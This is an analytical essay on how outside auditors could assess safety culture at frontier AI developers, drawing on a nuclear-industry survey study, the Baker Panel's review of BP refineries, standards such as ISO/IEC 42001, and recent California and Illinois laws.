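Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, tested whether plants with better scores on a safety culture survey also run better. The survey, conducted in 2010, invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site. Of the 6,333 invited, 48% responded, giving 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97% of those operating in the United States.

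The table shows how the overall survey score correlated with some of the performance measures. A negative number means that sites with higher scores had fewer problems.

| Problem | In 2010 | In 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety allegations that staff took to the regulator | Not significant | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings linked to poor handling of problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
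| Human errors | −0.36 | Not significant |
| Heightened oversight by the regulator | Not significant | −0.30 |
| Workplace accidents | Not significant | Not significant |

A correlation of −0.37 is moderate. If both measures followed bell curves, about 62% of the sites with above-average survey scores would have fewer shutdowns than the median site, compared with 50% if the two measures were unrelated. The full results cover 11 measures in each of two years, and 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were significant, when chance alone would produce about one.

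The study can't show that culture caused the difference. A recent emergency shutdown may itself have led a plant's staff to give lower scores. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for the industry's own safety institute, which owns the survey data. The researchers warn that a survey is not a full assessment of culture and that no established threshold separates a healthy score from an unhealthy one.

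The overall score had no significant link with ordinary workplace accidents, which is another reason for an AI audit not to judge the risk of disaster by injury rates. Statements about people's own sense of responsibility averaged 6.54 out of 7 but predicted performance poorly. An auditor will learn more by asking engineers what happened the last time a colleague raised a concern than by asking whether they personally care about safety.

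### The Baker Panel's review of BP

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker, examined one company in much more depth. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board then urged BP to commission an independent review of its safety culture and how it oversaw its five US refineries.

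The panel's staff interviewed about 360 hourly workers and 350 managers, supervisors and professionals at the refineries. They chose the BP hourly workers from lists, which the company and the union had drawn up together at four of the five sites. No BP or union representative sat in on the hourly workers' interviews, and the staff promised not to tell BP what the workers said. BP's lawyers did attend interviews with senior refinery managers.

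An outside firm ran an anonymous survey with 65 statements, and 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors (72%) took part. The panel had no other company's results for comparison, so it set its own rule of thumb that managers should look into an issue if more than 20% of a group gave negative answers, and pay it particular attention above 25%.

At the Texas City refinery, 32% of operators were dissatisfied with the system for reporting safety problems, as were 38% at Toledo. At Carson and Cherry Point, no more than 15% of any comparable group gave negative answers. A company-wide average would have hidden these differences. A frontier developer could likewise have a testing team that discusses problems openly and a product team in which nobody dares to delay a launch, so auditors would need to report results by team.

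Technical consultants also spent two weeks at each of four refineries, checking whether people followed the safety procedures. At the Whiting refinery, they found excess pressure at safety devices that protect a tower from bursting. Operators had recorded it at seven of eight devices in every quarterly log for two years. BP fixed the problem quickly once the consultants pointed it out.

### What earlier audits had missed

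BP already audited its refineries about every three years, as US law required. The audits usually lasted a week. Nearly all the auditors were BP employees. They needed ten years of experience, but BP gave them no formal training in auditing. They mainly checked that the required systems existed and met legal requirements. The panel's consultants believed that several of the problems they found at Whiting and Toledo had existed during an earlier audit.

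The auditors had noticed many other problems, but BP had not solved them. At Carson, they found 62 pressure vessels and 650 relief valves overdue for inspection in 2002, and 166 vessels and 134 valves overdue in 2005. Cherry Point had marked a finding about untested fire-water systems as closed, but the next auditors discovered that nobody had done the tests. They wrote that the refinery had closed it "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance". BP's executives received little of this information, although they could have asked for it.

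Certification auditors must check earlier nonconformities every year, so they already have the information to spot this pattern. If a developer closed 20 nonconformities last year and seven have come back, the auditors could report a recurrence rate of 35%, which would be better evidence about leadership than another interview with the chief executive.

### Four ways to strengthen the audit

#### An add-on standard

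Car and aircraft makers found ISO 9001 too general for their suppliers and added requirements. A parts supplier certified to IATF 16949, the car industry's standard, must meet both ISO 9001 and the additions. IATF 16949 requires top management to ensure that the people responsible for product conformity have the authority to stop production and shipments. It also requires a policy for escalating ethical concerns. AS9100, the aerospace standard, adds product safety and ethical behaviour to the topics staff must be aware of.

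ISO/IEC 42001 has gaps in the same places. A supplement for frontier developers could fill them with requirements such as these:

- Top management shall give a named person outside product development the authority to stop a release, and shall record every stop and every decision to lift one.
- People who build, test or approve a model shall be aware of its most severe known risks.
- The organization shall commission an anonymous survey of its risk culture every year and give the results to its governing body.

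Auditors could check the supplement during the visits they already make, and the lack of a stop power would become a nonconformity. Carmakers could impose their standard because suppliers depend on their orders, but few customers have that kind of power over a frontier developer, though governments, cloud providers or insurers might. The developers would probably help to write the supplement and could steer it towards what they already do.

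#### Tracing release decisions

An auditor can learn a lot from a few real decisions. The auditor would ask for a complete list of releases, including models that only staff use, and choose three without help from the company. For each release, they would find the earliest sign of a serious problem in test results, alerts or messages. They would then establish who saw it, how long it took to reach someone who could stop the release, and whether the document that person signed mentioned it. Separate interviews with the people involved would show whether they remember the same events.

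The auditor should choose the cases by judgment rather than at random. If a company mishandled two of its 20 releases, three random picks have only a 28% chance of including either one. Releases with a late date change, an unusual number of alerts or a recorded objection are more likely to reveal problems. Traces are harder to stage than interviews, but hindsight can distort them, as it can accident investigations, so the auditor should also look at how staff handled a few warnings that turned out to be harmless.

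#### Choosing and paying the auditor

The Gujarat experiment makes a fairly strong case for having someone other than the client pay the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, argues that keeping fees independent of the result isn't enough, because auditors may still hope for more work. The alternatives it lists include payment by insurers, from a pool run by a regulator, or by business customers in high-stakes sectors.

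Each payer has its own interests. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. A regulator's pool avoids this problem but requires a law. The Baker Panel shows that a report paid for by the client need not be mild. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*, the safety board's chair acknowledged that BP had formed and funded the panel, but still called its work independent and credible. However, the panel's members were well known and weren't hoping to be hired again the next year, and the public expected a report.

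#### Publishing the findings

The Baker Panel named each refinery in its published criticism, so workers could compare the report with what they knew and other companies could learn from it. The nuclear study reports results for the industry but doesn't give any site's score. Confidentiality may make staff and managers more candid, but it also prevents the public from telling which plants are good and which are bad.

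A developer could publish survey results by large department, along with the number of decisions traced and the number of findings that recurred. It could leave out names, technical details and anything that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar split, in which outsiders get a summary or redacted report and the board, executives and in some cases regulators get the full version.

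### A survey of 3,000 staff

Suppose a developer with 3,000 staff receives 600 answers to a survey of randomly chosen people, and 70% of them agree that they could object to a release without harming their careers. If everyone invited had answered honestly, the margin of error would be at most about 3.6 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence:

1.96 × √(0.25 / 600) × √((3,000 − 600) / (3,000 − 1)) ≈ 0.036

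The first two terms give 4.0 points, which is the margin for a very large workforce. The third term reduces this margin because the survey covers a fifth of the staff.

At the nuclear survey's 48% response rate, the developer would have to invite 1,250 people to get 600 answers. The people who don't answer may be the most afraid. Some of those who answer may give the safe reply because they think their manager could identify them. The right-hand column below shows an invented but plausible case.

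| Group | People | Say they could object | Actually feel able to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 600 | 420 (70%) | 360 (60%) |
| Did not answer | 650 | Unknown | 325 (50%) |
| Everyone invited | 1,250 | Unknown | 685 (55%) |

The survey result is about 15 points too high, more than four times the margin of error. Fear accounts for about 10 of those points and non-response for the other five. If the developer invited all 3,000 staff and got the same response rate, the margin would shrink to 1.9 points, but the result would still be about 15 points too high.

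The developer can reduce both errors. The firm that ran BP's survey scheduled sessions at the refineries and offered paper forms, and 61% of respondents used paper. A survey firm can also record who has answered separately from what they answered, and then phone a random sample of those who have not.

For the most sensitive questions, respondents can toss a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and the others answer honestly, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is only the result of the toss. If 60% say yes to "Have you kept quiet about a serious risk this year?", about 50 of those percentage points come from people who got heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered honestly, so the real share is about 20%. The coin toss makes this estimate less precise, with a margin of error of about 8 points for 600 answers.

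Anonymity also limits what a survey can report about small groups. The Baker Panel sensibly promised not to report results for any group of fewer than 15 people, but the people who approve releases at an AI developer may number only five or ten. A survey that protects their anonymity can't report their answers separately, so auditors would have to rely on interviews and traced decisions for the group that matters most.

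### Proposals and laws that could carry such audits

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models that only its own staff use, which would solve the problem that many certificates have too narrow a scope. They define four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they spend months, read release checklists and records of escalated concerns, and interview staff in several functions to compare practice with policy. An audit at this second level comes close to tracing how release decisions were made.

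The proposal includes a company-wide assessment of safety culture only at its third level, where audits last several years and someone other than the developer pays the auditors. It recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, so neither recommendation includes that assessment.

That order seems too cautious. The third level is technically difficult because auditors need full access to models and a reliable account of all computing use. A staff survey and 200 interviews require neither, and assessors carried out both at BP in 2006. A developer could add a survey and interviews to a second-level audit now. This would be new, because Brundage and colleagues know of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

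California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to describe in it how they incorporate national and international standards. A developer could mention ISO/IEC 42001 there, but it can describe how it uses a standard without meeting it, and the law requires neither a certificate nor an audit.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws. SB 315 requires developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million, a threshold given in Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The duty begins in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

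Law firms describe the scope of this audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to compliance with the Act's obligations and an assessment of internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) refers only to the section on safety frameworks. The difference matters for culture because the Act also requires an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), employees who use it must get monthly updates, and officers and directors must get quarterly summaries. If Skadden's broader description is right, auditors could check whether these updates and summaries are provided.

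Even then, a developer could comply without anyone asking whether staff trust the channel. An auditor could examine culture more directly if the framework contained promises about it. For example, a developer could copy the EU Code's indicators of a healthy risk culture into its framework, and the auditor could ask for the survey results. As with ISO/IEC 42001, though, a developer would have less to prove if it promised less.

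| Audit or law | Who pays the auditor | What outsiders see | Does it reach culture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The developer | The certificate | Only indirectly |
| Second assurance level | Not settled | A summary or redacted report | Partly, through interviews and decision records |
| Third assurance level | Someone other than the developer | A summary or redacted report | Yes |
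| California SB 53 | No audit | The developer's framework | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer hires the auditor | A report, under the law's publication rules | Only as far as the developer's framework or the reporting channel is in scope |

### Gaming, cost, confidentiality and weak measures

A developer can game any measure it knows about in advance. If managers' bonuses depend on survey scores, some will let their teams know which answers they expect. Auditors can limit this by setting no pass mark and by comparing sources that are hard to manipulate together. If 95% of staff agree that managers listen to concerns, but in three traced releases only one of six serious warnings reached the person who signed off on the release, the auditor should trust the traces and ask why the survey scores are so high.

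Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. The Baker Panel's staff interviewed about 7% of the refinery workforce. Interviewing the same share of 3,000 people would mean about 200 interviews, or 40 auditor days at five interviews a day. That would cost $200,000 at the $5,000 a day assumed earlier. The interviews and a 20-minute survey would take an average of about nine minutes of working time per employee. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a full audit at their second level would cost $1 million or more. A developer with billions in revenue could easily afford that, though a small company would struggle to.

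Developers have good reason to worry about confidentiality, since a record of a dangerous test result could help an attacker. Illinois has dealt with this by giving auditors unredacted material while letting the developer impose security and confidentiality protocols, as Wilson Sonsini explains. Auditors also don't need as much confidential information to assess culture as they do to assess a model's abilities. For example, an auditor can establish that a warning took 11 days to reach the head of risk without copying the prompt that led to the warning. Personnel records are more difficult, as the Baker Panel found when BP refused to hand over individual evaluations and disciplinary files and the panel had to accept examples and oral briefings instead.

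The hardest objection to answer is that surveys are weak evidence of culture. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* reports that a scale designed to measure safety culture at one plant failed to distinguish between groups that should have differed. Even the better results, from 63 nuclear sites, show only moderate correlations between survey scores and everyday performance, and there are too few frontier developers to repeat that study with them. Nobody has shown that a survey score predicts a catastrophe in any industry covered here.

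Auditors can still use a survey to decide where to look, as long as they don't treat it as a grade. They can compare teams, or the same team over time, without a universal threshold. If the share of testers who feel free to object falls from 80% to 55% in a year on a team of 80, the change is too large to attribute to chance, and the board should find out what happened.
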